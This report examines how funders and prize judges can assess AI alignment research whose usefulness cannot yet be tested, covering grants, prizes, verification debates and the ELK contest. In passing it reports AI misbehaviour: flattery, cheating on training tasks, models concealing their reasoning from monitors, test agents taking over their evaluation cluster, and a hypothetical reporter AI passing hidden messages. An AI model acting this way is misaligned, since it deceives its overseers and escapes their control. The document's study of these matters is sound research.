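# Judging alignment contributions before their usefulness can be tested

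## What is being judged and why the test comes late

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that funds such work on a large scale, adds that systems should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight and control. The problem arises because developers train a modern system by rewarding good results rather than programming its aims directly, so it may learn something other than what they intended. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* gives the familiar example of chatbots trained on the approval of human graders, a technique known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbots became more polite, but some also began to flatter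 users and indulge their delusions.

In this report, an alignment contribution is any theorem, experiment, training method, critique or new concept meant to help with AI alignment. Much of this work concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so funders have to decide what to pay for before anyone has built the systems needed to test whether they chose well.

Grants for alignment research are no longer small. The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities, had £27 million for its first 60 projects by February 2026, or about £450,000 each on average. (UK AISI planned a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.) In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to a single new nonprofit,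 Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of that depends on hiring and computing needs, and the funder took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, put around $12 million into technical alignment and oversight in the whole of 2024, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that only 30 to 60 people in the world do AI safety grantmaking.

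### Grants, prizes and retroactive funding

An ordinary grant funds a project that has not begun, so its judges have a plan to assess but no results. Applicants to the Alignment Project, for example, first sent in an expression of interest. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for it: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (tangible outputs and a route to their use), and whether the team and its budget look likely to deliver. More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them and assigned research sponsors to help those applicants improve their proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Grantees are paid monthly in arrears, against milestone reports, and at the end UK AISI reviews a final report to see whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. A project can pass that review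 without anyone knowing whether its outcomes will help with later AI.

A prize is money that a funder promises in advance for work that meets stated conditions, and judges decide which entries meet them. AI Alignment Awards, for instance, offered up to $100,000 for work on two stated problems. Unlike grant reviewers, prize judges see finished work, but they have to assess it against conditions written before anyone had seen an entry. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) argues that prizes suit problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and its examples include a $50,000 competition to find a hidden trigger that the organisers had planted in a model. The organisers could recognise a right answer at once because they already knew the trigger, whereas nobody already knows the answer to alignment.

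Under retroactive funding, the funder pays for work already done, according to how valuable it now looks. The researcher need not have entered a competition or known that money was available. Some schemes add impact certificates, which are tradable shares in the credit for a project. Max Harms, who manages a fund for research on corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down), awarded $27,000 retroactively in July 2026 and another $48,000 that September. Harms (2026) writes in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* that the choices reflect one person's perspective and that readers should not take the size of each award too seriously.

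OscarD says the appeal of retroactive funding is that it pays only for work that was actually valuable. That holds only if the payment comes late enough to tell. Harms awarded $14,000 to a paper dated October 2025, less than a year after the work was done. Harms could read the finished argument, and called it perhaps the clearest advance of the year while seeing no huge leaps anywhere, but could not yet see the idea working in the kind of system it is for. Retroactive funders can wait longer, but researchers then have to finance themselves in the meantime, and some are too poor or too cautious to do that.

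### Correctness, understanding and future usefulness

"Is this good work?" combines at least three questions. The first is whether the work is correct, meaning that the proof is valid or the experiment shows what its write-up reports. The second is whether it adds understanding, by teaching a competent reader something about AI systems that was not known before. The third, which funders usually care about most, is future usefulness, or how much the work will help with AI systems more capable than any that exist when it is judged.

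Science has long-established ways to judge correctness and understanding. Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal now open for submissions, pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. There is no comparable process for judging future usefulness, so people who want to estimate it tend to use a proxy. In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a donor cares more about impact than about whether an organisation meets its stated deliverable, but finds impact too hard to measure. The donor instead asks forecasters whether a named outside actor will take some costly, documented action based on the work by the end of 2028. The donor grants that uptake is not the same as impact, since people can take up a bad idea.

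How far a judge can get today depends on the kind of entry.

| Kind of entry | Correct? | Adds understanding? | Future usefulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Yes, by checking the proof | Largely, by expert reading | Open: later systems may not meet its assumptions |
| Experiment on a current model | Yes, by repeating it | Partly: later experiments can change the reading | Open: stronger models may behave differently |
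| Proposed training method | Yes, for the models tried | Partly, if the reason it works is clear | Open: nobody has tried it at the scale that matters |
| New way of framing a problem | Only for consistency | By expert opinion | Open, and dependent on what others build from it |

Even the theorem, which looks the safest, may not be useful if real training doesn't meet its assumptions. Resolution, founded by researchers from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus, wants to prove what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are results showing that a training procedure brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level once quantities such as training time and data grow large enough. Such guarantees exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the technology behind every leading model. Resolution plans to prove them under assumptions about the training process,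 rather than for neural networks themselves, and to move real practice as close to those assumptions as it can. Its launch announcement gives the example of debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can supervise them. Someone might prove that debate is safe at equilibrium, the point where neither side gains by changing its strategy. Even with a flawless proof, the method could be useless if practical training never reaches that equilibrium.

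*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), which won $14,000 from Harms, is close to this kind. Hudson starts from the worry that an AI with a half-learned goal has reason to resist further training, because a new goal would interfere with the old one. Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown, and tries to construct such goals. Readers can already check whether the construction satisfies the definition, but the mathematics cannot settle whether developers could get such a goal into a very capable model or whether it would stay there.

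Experiments on current models are easy to repeat but hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) compares two. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code, and it began to behave badly in general, praising Hitler and telling a bored user to try expired medicines. Some people in AI safety found this encouraging, because if one bad habit spreads that widely, perhaps a few good ones would too. Then in August 2026 Qi and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a version of the company's model Claude on the worst of its training tasks, the ones that rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat readily, yet it behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tests unrelated to hacking or grading, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.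 The two results do not contradict each other, since the training differed. But a judge who paid for the hopeful interpretation in 2025 would have been paying for a shaky forecast, even though the experiment behind it was correct.

Judging a new training method partly means forecasting whether it will work on larger models. In November 2026 Goodfire published a technique that uses probes, which are small models trained to detect the internal activity associated with a concept such as cheating. Booth describes a trial in which models received maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to penalise signs of cheating in the model's internal activity, and reports that cheating fell sharply. It has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading systems. Thomas Fel, a co-author,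 expects probes to work better on larger models because he thinks those models will represent concepts more cleanly. He may be right, but a judge who awarded the paper a prize now would be rewarding it partly for that untested expectation.

A new framing gives a judge the least evidence to work with. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that developers stop trying to load a fixed set of values into a model and instead give it the one overriding objective of empowering designated people to guide, correct and control it. A judge can ask whether the idea is coherent and whether it makes other problems easier to think about, but has no proof to verify and no measured effect to reproduce. Harms, who also manages the corrigibility fund, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed: no benchmarks, no training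 runs, no papers testing it. This lack of follow-up is weak evidence against the idea, because researchers neglect good framings for many reasons. Anyone judging it has to predict what other researchers will do with it, as well as how future machines will behave.

### Why future usefulness stays open

The most obvious obstacle is that the system does not exist yet. Resolution's founders write that the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to give confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Researchers observe a model in situations they control, during training or in a chosen test, but they need to know how it will act over long tasks in the world, where they lack that control. The real test requires building the system, so its result comes too late to guide funding and perhaps too late to guide the decision to build.

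Testing on today's models does not get round this, because strong models are not simply larger versions of weak ones, and the differences affect how well safety methods work. One common method is to read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, which catches misbehaviour if the model writes its plans down. Booth reports that models which suspect someone is watching can be selective about what they write, and increasingly do the work without writing it at all, so the method weakens as the models improve. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a summary of a lecture series by Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, reports that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that no proposed fix is reliable yet. Tests on weak models can also underrate a method. If Fel is right that larger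 models have cleaner concepts, a probe method might look mediocre on a small model and do well on a large one, and a judge who relied on the small model's results would reject something useful.

People in the field disagree about how much this matters, depending on whether they expect to be able to learn from failure. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When an engine fails from metal fatigue, regulators require inspections, and flying gets safer. On this view, research done far ahead of the systems has little to find, and evidence about any method will come from ordinary use. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* partly supports this view, crediting gradual deployment with revealing problems early and giving concrete evidence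 of what works. But OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, in part to support research that would matter if today's dominant methods don't scale.

The blog answers Decker with a parable. Slow, dim demons enslave a clever man, beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and conclude from his good behaviour that they can safely make a million stronger copies of him. His behaviour under threat of beatings is very weak evidence of what the copies will do once they outnumber the demons. The analogy assumes that an AI has something like a captive's resentment, which Decker could fairly dispute, but even without resentment, behaviour under control is a poor guide to behaviour after control has gone. Aviation learns from crashes because the regulators, the factories and most of the public survive each one. An AI takeover would leave no one able to introduce new inspection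 rules, and Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

Near misses do occur, which gives Decker's side some support. Christiano describes an incident in which AI agents under test by OpenAI took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation, and finds that it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not aim for a complete takeover. People survived that incident and are studying it. The delay therefore varies between contributions. A method against flattery will be tested within months of release, so a patient funder can wait for the result, but a method against takeover may never get a test that anyone can use. Even if no takeover happens, it would be hard to tell which piece of research, if any, prevented it.

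### False awards and missed contributions

Judges who decide under these conditions will sometimes pay for work that only looks like progress (a false award) and sometimes pass over real progress (a missed contribution).

A false award first harms the funder and the entrants who deserved the money, but the greater harm falls on people outside the competition. Other researchers use awards to decide where to look, and some will spend a year building on the winner. If a developer then relies on the method in a powerful system, the risk falls on users and the public, who had no say in the judging. Entrants can make false awards more likely without being dishonest. OscarD warns that people who can guess what a panel likes will optimise for looking good.

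When a contribution is missed, its author is the first to lose, and loses most under a prize or a retroactive scheme, because they have already done the work unpaid. Everyone the work would have helped also loses, without knowing it. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which reports on a general grants programme, describes how this happens. The programme funded 42 of 654 applications, and its organiser told the rest that many had great ideas, some of which the evaluators could not examine deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting. FAR.AI, in *Grantmaking*, cites limited evaluation capacity as the reason it considers only researchers whom established experts have nominated. That rule probably keeps out a lot of weak work, but it also excludes unknown researchers with strange and correct ideas whom no expert has yet had reason to nominate.

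If prize judges overlook a good entry, the work still exists, and someone may find it later and pay for it. But when a funder rejects a good grant proposal, the work often never gets done for lack of money, so nobody can discover the mistake by reviewing the work later.

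## Whether a judge can recognise real progress

Before a funder writes the rules of a contest, it has to decide whether anyone can judge the entries. Experts can spot some bad work, but people in the field disagree about whether someone who could not have produced a real advance would recognise one among many similar-looking entries.

Much of this disagreement developed around the slightly different question of whether people could delegate alignment research to AI systems and check the results. The arguments mostly apply to prizes too, because a prize judge also has to accept or reject work delegated to strangers.

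### The case that checking is easier than producing

Many things are harder to make than to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check.

Christiano thinks research is easier to check than to produce. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups. Yudkowsky doubted that people could check alignment work done by a powerful AI. Christiano answers that in practical research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

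Christiano offered no argument for this at first, but he gave examples when a reader asked, and most of them come with conditions. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to think of it, but that person is already in the field. Software is easier to check than to write if the checker can run it and the programmer supplies clear explanations and good tests. A machine learning paper usually contains too little information to settle whether its result holds, so the checker also needs the code or an independent replication. Christiano says he has the same intuition about philosophy papers and alignment ideas, and grants that other people don't share it.

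Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, makes a fuller case in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. He admits that academic research is notoriously hard to evaluate, but thinks reviewers pick up a real signal even there. He cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate reviewing committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject papers, even though, by his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and only 12 to review (four reviews of three hours each).

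That figure is less impressive than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same papers. The reviewers agreed more often than that, but their agreement does not show that they were right. Leike concedes part of this. He claims only that the principle holds for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

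He also says that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. That would be very bad, but this is no reason to think the premise false. Leike makes the same claim about alignment research in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

For a prize, then, the optimistic argument holds only if entrants provide enough evidence to check, the judge knows the field well enough to understand it, and entrants are trying to be right rather than to get past the judge. Checking must also be easy enough for the judge to do, not just easier than producing the work. If an advance takes ten years to find and one year to check, checking is ten times faster but still too much work for any normal judging panel.

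### When checking is the harder job

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the optimists' intuition comes from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he looks at the best-known formal version of the claim, the conjecture that P does not equal NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture compares checking with solving only where checking is already easy. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. Wentworth's example is a computer program that halts, or eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

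Christiano replied that a customer who asks for a program that halts doesn't have to accept an arbitrary one. If the program's behaviour is obscure, the customer can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. A prize judge can likewise put the burden of proof on entrants and reject whatever is too obscure to follow. This answers the halting example, but the judge will also reject a correct idea whose author can't yet explain it.

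Wentworth's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that to know a safety method has no serious flaw, a judge has to consider every way it could fail, while an entrant who wants to hide a flaw needs only one place to put it. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost no one would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence.

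Ordinary reviewers miss a lot. Reasoning Lab's *Experts and Expertise* relays an editor's account of a test by the medical journal BMJ, whose staff put eight errors into a paper and sent it out for review. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and quite a lot found none. These reviewers only had to notice errors in a finished paper, which is less than a prize panel has to do.

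Christiano accepts that a determined attacker has the advantage of choosing where to hide the flaw. But he points out that confirming a flaw is usually easy once someone else has found it. When he looked at results from a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, he found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. A judge with access to good critics could therefore do much better than a judge working alone.

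Another participant in that debate replied that confirming a particular fault is different from confirming that there are none. A panel can invite criticism, fix or reject whatever the critics break, and repeat, but the critics may stop finding faults only because they have run out of time or ideas. Wentworth added that if people could not recognise some flaws even when shown them, we should not expect to have noticed many examples. Christiano thought people could still look for such flaws in fields where the truth eventually becomes known. For instance, if two experts disagree about whether a program has a security hole, one can settle it by breaking in.

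Both men have a valid point. Critics make bad entries much easier to reject, so a contest should have them. But they provide weaker grounds for paying for an entry, particularly one about future systems that nobody can yet break into.

Most people who enter an alignment contest presumably want to help, but selection can favour misleading work even when nobody intends to mislead. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, discussing research done by AI, objected that choosing the strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also favours the ones that fool the reviewer. People call this Goodharting, after an economist's warning about targets. The contest ends up rewarding work that suits the judge's tastes instead of the quality those tastes were supposed to track. Two hundred sincere entrants will make different mistakes, and the mistakes that survive judging will tend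 to be the ones the judge is bad at spotting. Leike acknowledges that any measure of alignment research breaks down if people optimise for it too hard, but thinks some measures stay useful for a while. He may well be right about a small first contest, but by the fifth, with the same judges and published winners, entrants will know much more about what gets past the judges.

Wentworth thinks his main disagreement with Christiano is over whether checking solutions is generally easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he came to believe it was, and worked through the consequences, his other views would mostly match Christiano's.

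### Choosing someone who can judge

Even if good judges exist, the funder still has to find them. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), Wentworth imagines Jeff Bezos trying to buy a cure for cancer. Some way of spending a billion dollars would probably produce a cure in five years, and perhaps someone knows what it is. But Bezos could not pick that person out of the thousands who claim to know, many of them sincerely. Wentworth concludes that when non-experts can't distinguish expertise from noise, "money cannot buy expertise".

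A funder who can't evaluate alignment research also can't easily evaluate people who say they can, so hiring a panel doesn't solve this problem. This is partly because a novice doesn't know which questions to ask. For example, someone hiring a programmer may check that the program runs but not think to ask whether anyone else could modify it.

One suggested partial remedy is to trust people who go out of their way to correct popular misconceptions, since a fraud who relies on credulous people has little reason to do so. This may expose frauds, but not honest experts with mistaken theories, who will correct people just as energetically. A funder could also copy the BMJ and give prospective judges a paper with planted errors. This would test, at modest cost, whether they can spot errors, but not whether they can recognise useless ideas, because nobody can yet plant an idea that is known to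 be useless for superintelligence.

Leike gives nutritional supplements as an example of a market where buyers can't judge quality. Supplements often lack the ingredients and benefits promised on the label, and sometimes contain contaminants, but a customer would need an expensive laboratory to find out, so low-quality products flood the market. Alignment funders are worse off in one respect, because no one can yet test whether a contribution is useful.

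Wentworth makes a similar point by comparing alignment with cancer research. Even if cancer research funds a lot of poor work, clinical trials eventually show whether a treatment helps patients, so some of the good work survives. Alignment has no comparable outcome that shows independently whether the research is succeeding. He worries that a large influx of money would fill the field with people doing useless work, who would then set the standards by which everyone judged success. He compares the result to the story of a farmer who ties a ribbon round the tree where a leprechaun's gold is buried, goes home for a shovel, and returns to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest. The gold is still there, but the original ribbon no longer helps him find it.

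Critics replied that machine learning still makes progress despite being an enormous field with a lot of public funding. They added that much alignment research also has decent feedback, including experiments and attempts to understand the inside of a model. Wentworth agrees that such research can be useful, but he worries that people will gravitate to problems with good feedback, while the most dangerous problems are dangerous partly because nobody gets good feedback about them.

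Christiano agrees with some of this, despite his confidence about checking. He thinks many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards tractable problems. He also expects the highest-level questions to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment. Still, he thinks researchers can learn something beforehand. They have small-scale models of alignment failures, as well as unmet standards for understanding models and unanswered theoretical questions. But neither researchers nor a judge can tell clearly which small-scale models are the right analogies.

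Yudkowsky is gloomier. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he doesn't claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and the unlimited retries that science usually has. But he doubts that the field could recognise real progress without those retries. He has argued since 2021 that most alignment research is fake, pointless or predictable, because people choose projects that they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper. He expects more money to produce mainly more papers of this kind. His explanation is plausible even if he judges the research too harshly. If funders can't tell such papers from real advances, writing them is the safer way to earn a living, and a large prize makes it more lucrative.

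Yudkowsky's verdict is also an expert judgement, and a funder has to decide whether to trust it. Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky has special expertise in how research progresses, and notes that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson. Another alignment researcher complained that people had seen Yudkowsky dismiss results as trivial when they surprised nearly everyone else, including the people who found them. Yudkowsky has said that Christiano's foundational ideas are all wrong, but counts him among the few people who are even trying to have any. A funder who asked both men to judge the same contest would learn a lot about the entries but would still have to decide which judge to believe.

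### Easy and hard entries

The disagreement is much smaller when only one kind of entry is considered. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, argues in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025) that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. Christiano draws his examples mostly from the parts that are easier to evaluate, while Wentworth draws his mostly from the harder ones.

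Counterexamples best support the optimists' view that a judge can recognise real progress, because a judge can check one without having been able to find it. Suppose someone claims that Hudson's construction of corrigible goals fails in a particular situation. Finding that situation might take months and a good deal of ingenuity, but a competent judge can work through it in an afternoon and see whether the AI gains an incentive to avoid shutdown.

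Proofs are nearly as good, but their flaws can be hard to notice. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw that was easy to confirm once he had pointed it out. Today an entrant can write a proof in a formal language that a computer checks line by line, and Leike gives this as a case where people can be sure of accepting only correct proofs. The judge then needs to read only the statement of the theorem and its assumptions, though the computer can't determine whether later systems will meet those assumptions.

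Judges can accept an experiment's results and still disagree about whether it deserves an award. One researcher gave Yudkowsky the example of experiments on whether larger models cope better with situations unlike their training. The researcher, like others in machine learning, had expected larger models to do worse, and so found the opposite result informative. Yudkowsky replied that he would have learned nothing about alignment from either result, since an AI dangerous enough to matter would cope well with new situations anyway. Repeating the experiment would not resolve this, because they disagree about what the result is evidence for. Judges awarding a prize for important experiments would have to take a side.

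Proposed training methods are also hard to judge because future researchers will get to choose the details. Christiano criticises Yudkowsky for rejecting research directions because particular versions of them fail. The fair question is whether any version could work. Critics are good at finding flaws in the version in front of them, so a panel that pays only for proposals they can't break will pass over some flawed first drafts of methods that would later have worked. But a judge who excuses every failure because somebody may fix it later can't tell promising proposals from hopeless ones.

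The optimists' argument is weakest for new framings, whose value depends on what other researchers later do with them. Even an expert judge can only predict that, not check it. OscarD notes the same problem in policy work, where deciding whether an idea is good can be harder than coming up with it. Christiano's mediocre computer scientist does recognise important concepts, but in theoretical computer science a good concept soon leads to theorems, and people in the field have spent years watching which concepts did. Leike admits that the best available measure of conceptual progress in alignment is whether other researchers think there has been any, and that they largely disagree.

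### The billion-dollar challenge

Some people have proposed attracting new talent with a very large prize. In a list of research problems, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked which alignment result or product would deserve a $1 billion prize. He thought funders would be excited by a well-designed prize, but expected that judging it and wording it to prevent spurious wins would take a lot of work.

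Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked into the idea in autumn 2022. The study took about 16 hours, and its author, a self-described junior generalist, called it very preliminary and likely to contain mistakes. The author was mildly excited about the project, but only if someone ran it especially well, and estimated that it would probably cost between $10 million and $2 billion.

The estimate of benefits started from the Millennium Prizes, seven awards of $1 million each for famous problems in mathematics. The author guessed that these had attracted 7 million hours of research over roughly twenty years. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract a fortieth of that, or about 175,000 hours, compared with the roughly 3.1 million hours that had ever been spent on AI safety. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of research. The author suspected that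 $100 million would draw nearly as many entrants.

The comparison is generous to alignment, and the author came to doubt it because the Millennium Prizes carry so much prestige. Solutions to the prize problems are also easier to judge, since mathematicians can check a proof. Counting hours of research doesn't show whether anyone could identify the useful ones. The author's list of risks is more informative about that.

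| Risk listed by Rethink Priorities | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| Publicity spreads dangerous ideas about AI | Avoid alignment terms in the questions, though this may excite people about AI without warning them |
| Outsiders make AI more capable by accident | The author was not sure of one |
| A bad question sends many people in the wrong direction | Launch only if alignment researchers nearly all accept the question, likely entrants respond well and a strong sceptic has attacked it |
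| The contest looks vague or frivolous and harms the field's reputation | Get respected machine learning researchers to endorse it, and promote it quietly through universities |
| The money or time would do more elsewhere, for instance as large salaries | None given |
| Entrants don't understand or trust the judging | Choose problems close to engineering, where an answer either works or doesn't |

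The difficulty of choosing judges complicates the remedies for both bad questions and distrusted judging. Requiring near-consensus on the question is sensible, but researchers who largely disagree about what counts as conceptual progress may never reach it. A panel would also need to be skilled at comparing alignment research agendas to work out which are most valuable, and the study cites an estimate that between zero and five people were then doing this. Choosing engineering problems would make judging much easier by leaving out most of the theory and philosophy. A contest organiser could reasonably do this, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks, like Wentworth, that the dangerous problems lie there.

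Other versions of the idea leave the question open and rely on the judges. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* (2022) suggests paying people who work on making AI more powerful $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers "can't shoot down". The main aim is to show those researchers that the problem is real, which might work even if no one won. But awarding the $100 million this way would treat the critics' failure to find a flaw as proof that there isn't one. OscarD considers a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars that would pay out only if a diverse panel agreed with high certainty that someone had solved alignment. Such a panel would rarely award the prize by mistake, but it would probably also pay nothing for many years, and OscarD prefers to reward smaller improvements along the way.

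### What one judge's mistakes cost

A small calculation shows how good a judge has to be. Suppose a contest receives 200 entries, of which 4 are real progress. A fairly capable judge passes 80% of the real entries and only 10% of the others, and every entry that passes wins the same award.

- Real awards: 80% of 4 = 3.2
- False awards: 10% of 196 = 19.6
- Precision of awards (the share of paid entries that are real progress): 3.2 ÷ (3.2 + 19.6) = 14%

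These figures are averages over many such contests, so they include fractions of an award. About six of every seven awards go to work that only looks like progress, even though the judge assesses 90% of entries correctly. This is because only 4 entries are real progress, and a small error rate on the other 196 produces more winners than a high success rate on those 4.

The contest can be worth its cost even with low precision. Call the size of each award A and the value of a real contribution V. If false awards do no harm beyond their cost, the contest breaks even when 3.2 × V equals 22.8 × A, so a real contribution has to be worth about 7 times the award. With awards of $50,000, that is about $356,000. Many funders would accept that risk for alignment research. But V should include only the value that the contest adds, and OscarD points out that a prize doesn't necessarily cause the work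 that wins it. If the author would have done and published the work anyway, the contest may have bought only some extra attention for it.

The table shows how the break-even value changes with the judge and the entries.

| Case | Real awards | False awards | Precision | Break-even value of a real contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.2 | 19.6 | 14% | 7.1 awards |
| Judge passes every real entry | 4 | 19.6 | 17% | 5.9 awards |
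| Judge passes only 1% of the others | 3.2 | 2.0 | 62% | 1.6 awards |
| Judge can't tell them apart and passes 10% of everything | 0.4 | 19.6 | 2% | 50 awards |
| Twice as many persuasive but empty entries | 3.2 | 39.2 | 7.5% | 13.3 awards |
| Each false award also wastes research worth 2 awards | 3.2 | 19.6 | 14% | 19.4 awards |
| Both of the last two changes | 3.2 | 39.2 | 7.5% | 37.8 awards |

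Good entries are so rare that recognising more of them barely helps, but rejecting bad entries more reliably helps a great deal. A contest for counterexamples might come close to the 1% case, since judges can check each one. A panel judging new framings could be closer to the judge who can't tell good entries from bad, and paying for framings would then make sense only if a good one were worth about fifty times the award. A second judge might reduce the number of false awards, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

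A thousand obviously bad entries would take up the judge's time but add almost nothing to the funder's spending on awards, because empty entries win awards only if they persuade the judge. In the starting case, 19.6 empty entries get past the judge. If a bigger prize or easy AI writing doubles that number, the contest grows by only about a tenth, but a real contribution then has to be worth 13 awards instead of 7. So Yudkowsky's worry about money can come true even if most new entrants are honest and most of their entries are easy to reject.

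Misdirected research can cost more than the awards themselves. If each false award of $50,000 leads someone to spend a year and $100,000 building on an idea that doesn't work, the break-even condition becomes 3.2 × V = 22.8 × A + 19.6 × H, where H is the harm done by each false award. A real contribution now has to be worth about $970,000. A funder can reduce H by calling an award provisional or publishing the judges' doubts with it, but either would also make the 3.2 deserved awards somewhat less prestigious.

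The size of a grand prize might hardly matter. If a developer builds a powerful system because a panel has declared alignment solved, a false award could do as much damage as a true solution would do good. In that case, ignoring the prize money, more than half of the panel's awards would need to go to true solutions for it to do more good than harm. At a precision of 14%, the panel would do net harm even if a false solution caused only a sixth as much damage as a real one prevented.

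## Writing the success criteria before entries arrive

A funder running a contest has to tell entrants its success criteria, the conditions an entry must meet to win money, before judging starts. The criteria show strangers what to work on, and judges need them to justify rejections, especially when many entries are persuasive but empty. Criteria for contests in and around alignment have ranged from a list of objections that every entry had to survive to a promise that one person would decide.

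### Surviving every known counterexample

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. ELK is the problem of getting an AI to answer honestly when it knows something that the people questioning it can't check.

The standard example is a vault with a diamond in it. An AI runs the vault, and its owners watch through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers the owners' questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen that shows it still on its pedestal. The predictor's internal state may still contain the information that the diamond was stolen. A reporter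 that has learned to pass on that information will answer that the diamond is gone, while one that has learned to give the answer a person watching the camera would believe will answer that it is safe. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers in training, so good training scores don't show which kind the developers have, and the second kind may be simpler to learn.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed features of an imaginary world in which every training strategy so far had failed. In that world, honest translation takes far more computation than imitating a person, and after some kinds of tampering no further investigation would reveal that anything was wrong. An entrant had to propose a strategy that would work even there, or show that some of the features could not occur together. An entrant could win at least $5,000 without a full solution, if the organisers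 had to add something new to the list to break the strategy. The organisers offered $50,000 for a sufficiently promising idea that they had not already considered, or one that took a new idea to break.

A winner had therefore proposed something that failed in a new way, which is sensible to reward when nobody expects a solution. The organisers could tell whether they already knew how to break a proposal, even though they couldn't tell whether it would help to control a superintelligence.

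For example, one popular family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied more, because an honest reporter's answers change when the diamond disappears, even if the picture stays the same. These proposals failed immediately because a reporter can vary its answers at random. This objection was already on the list, and the organisers gave the best such proposals an honourable mention worth $1,000.

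Other entrants suggested rewarding answers that were useful as well as varied. Developers would train a second AI on some task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when its answers helped. True answers should help a lot with this, and random ones seem useless. The organisers replied that the reporter could send the second AI hidden messages by varying its phrasing, or by using a code to answer questions that people can't settle, while still telling the owners that the diamond was safe. They thought a reporter would essentially always have some way to do this, so their objection needed no substantial new assumption. These proposals also earned only honourable mentions.

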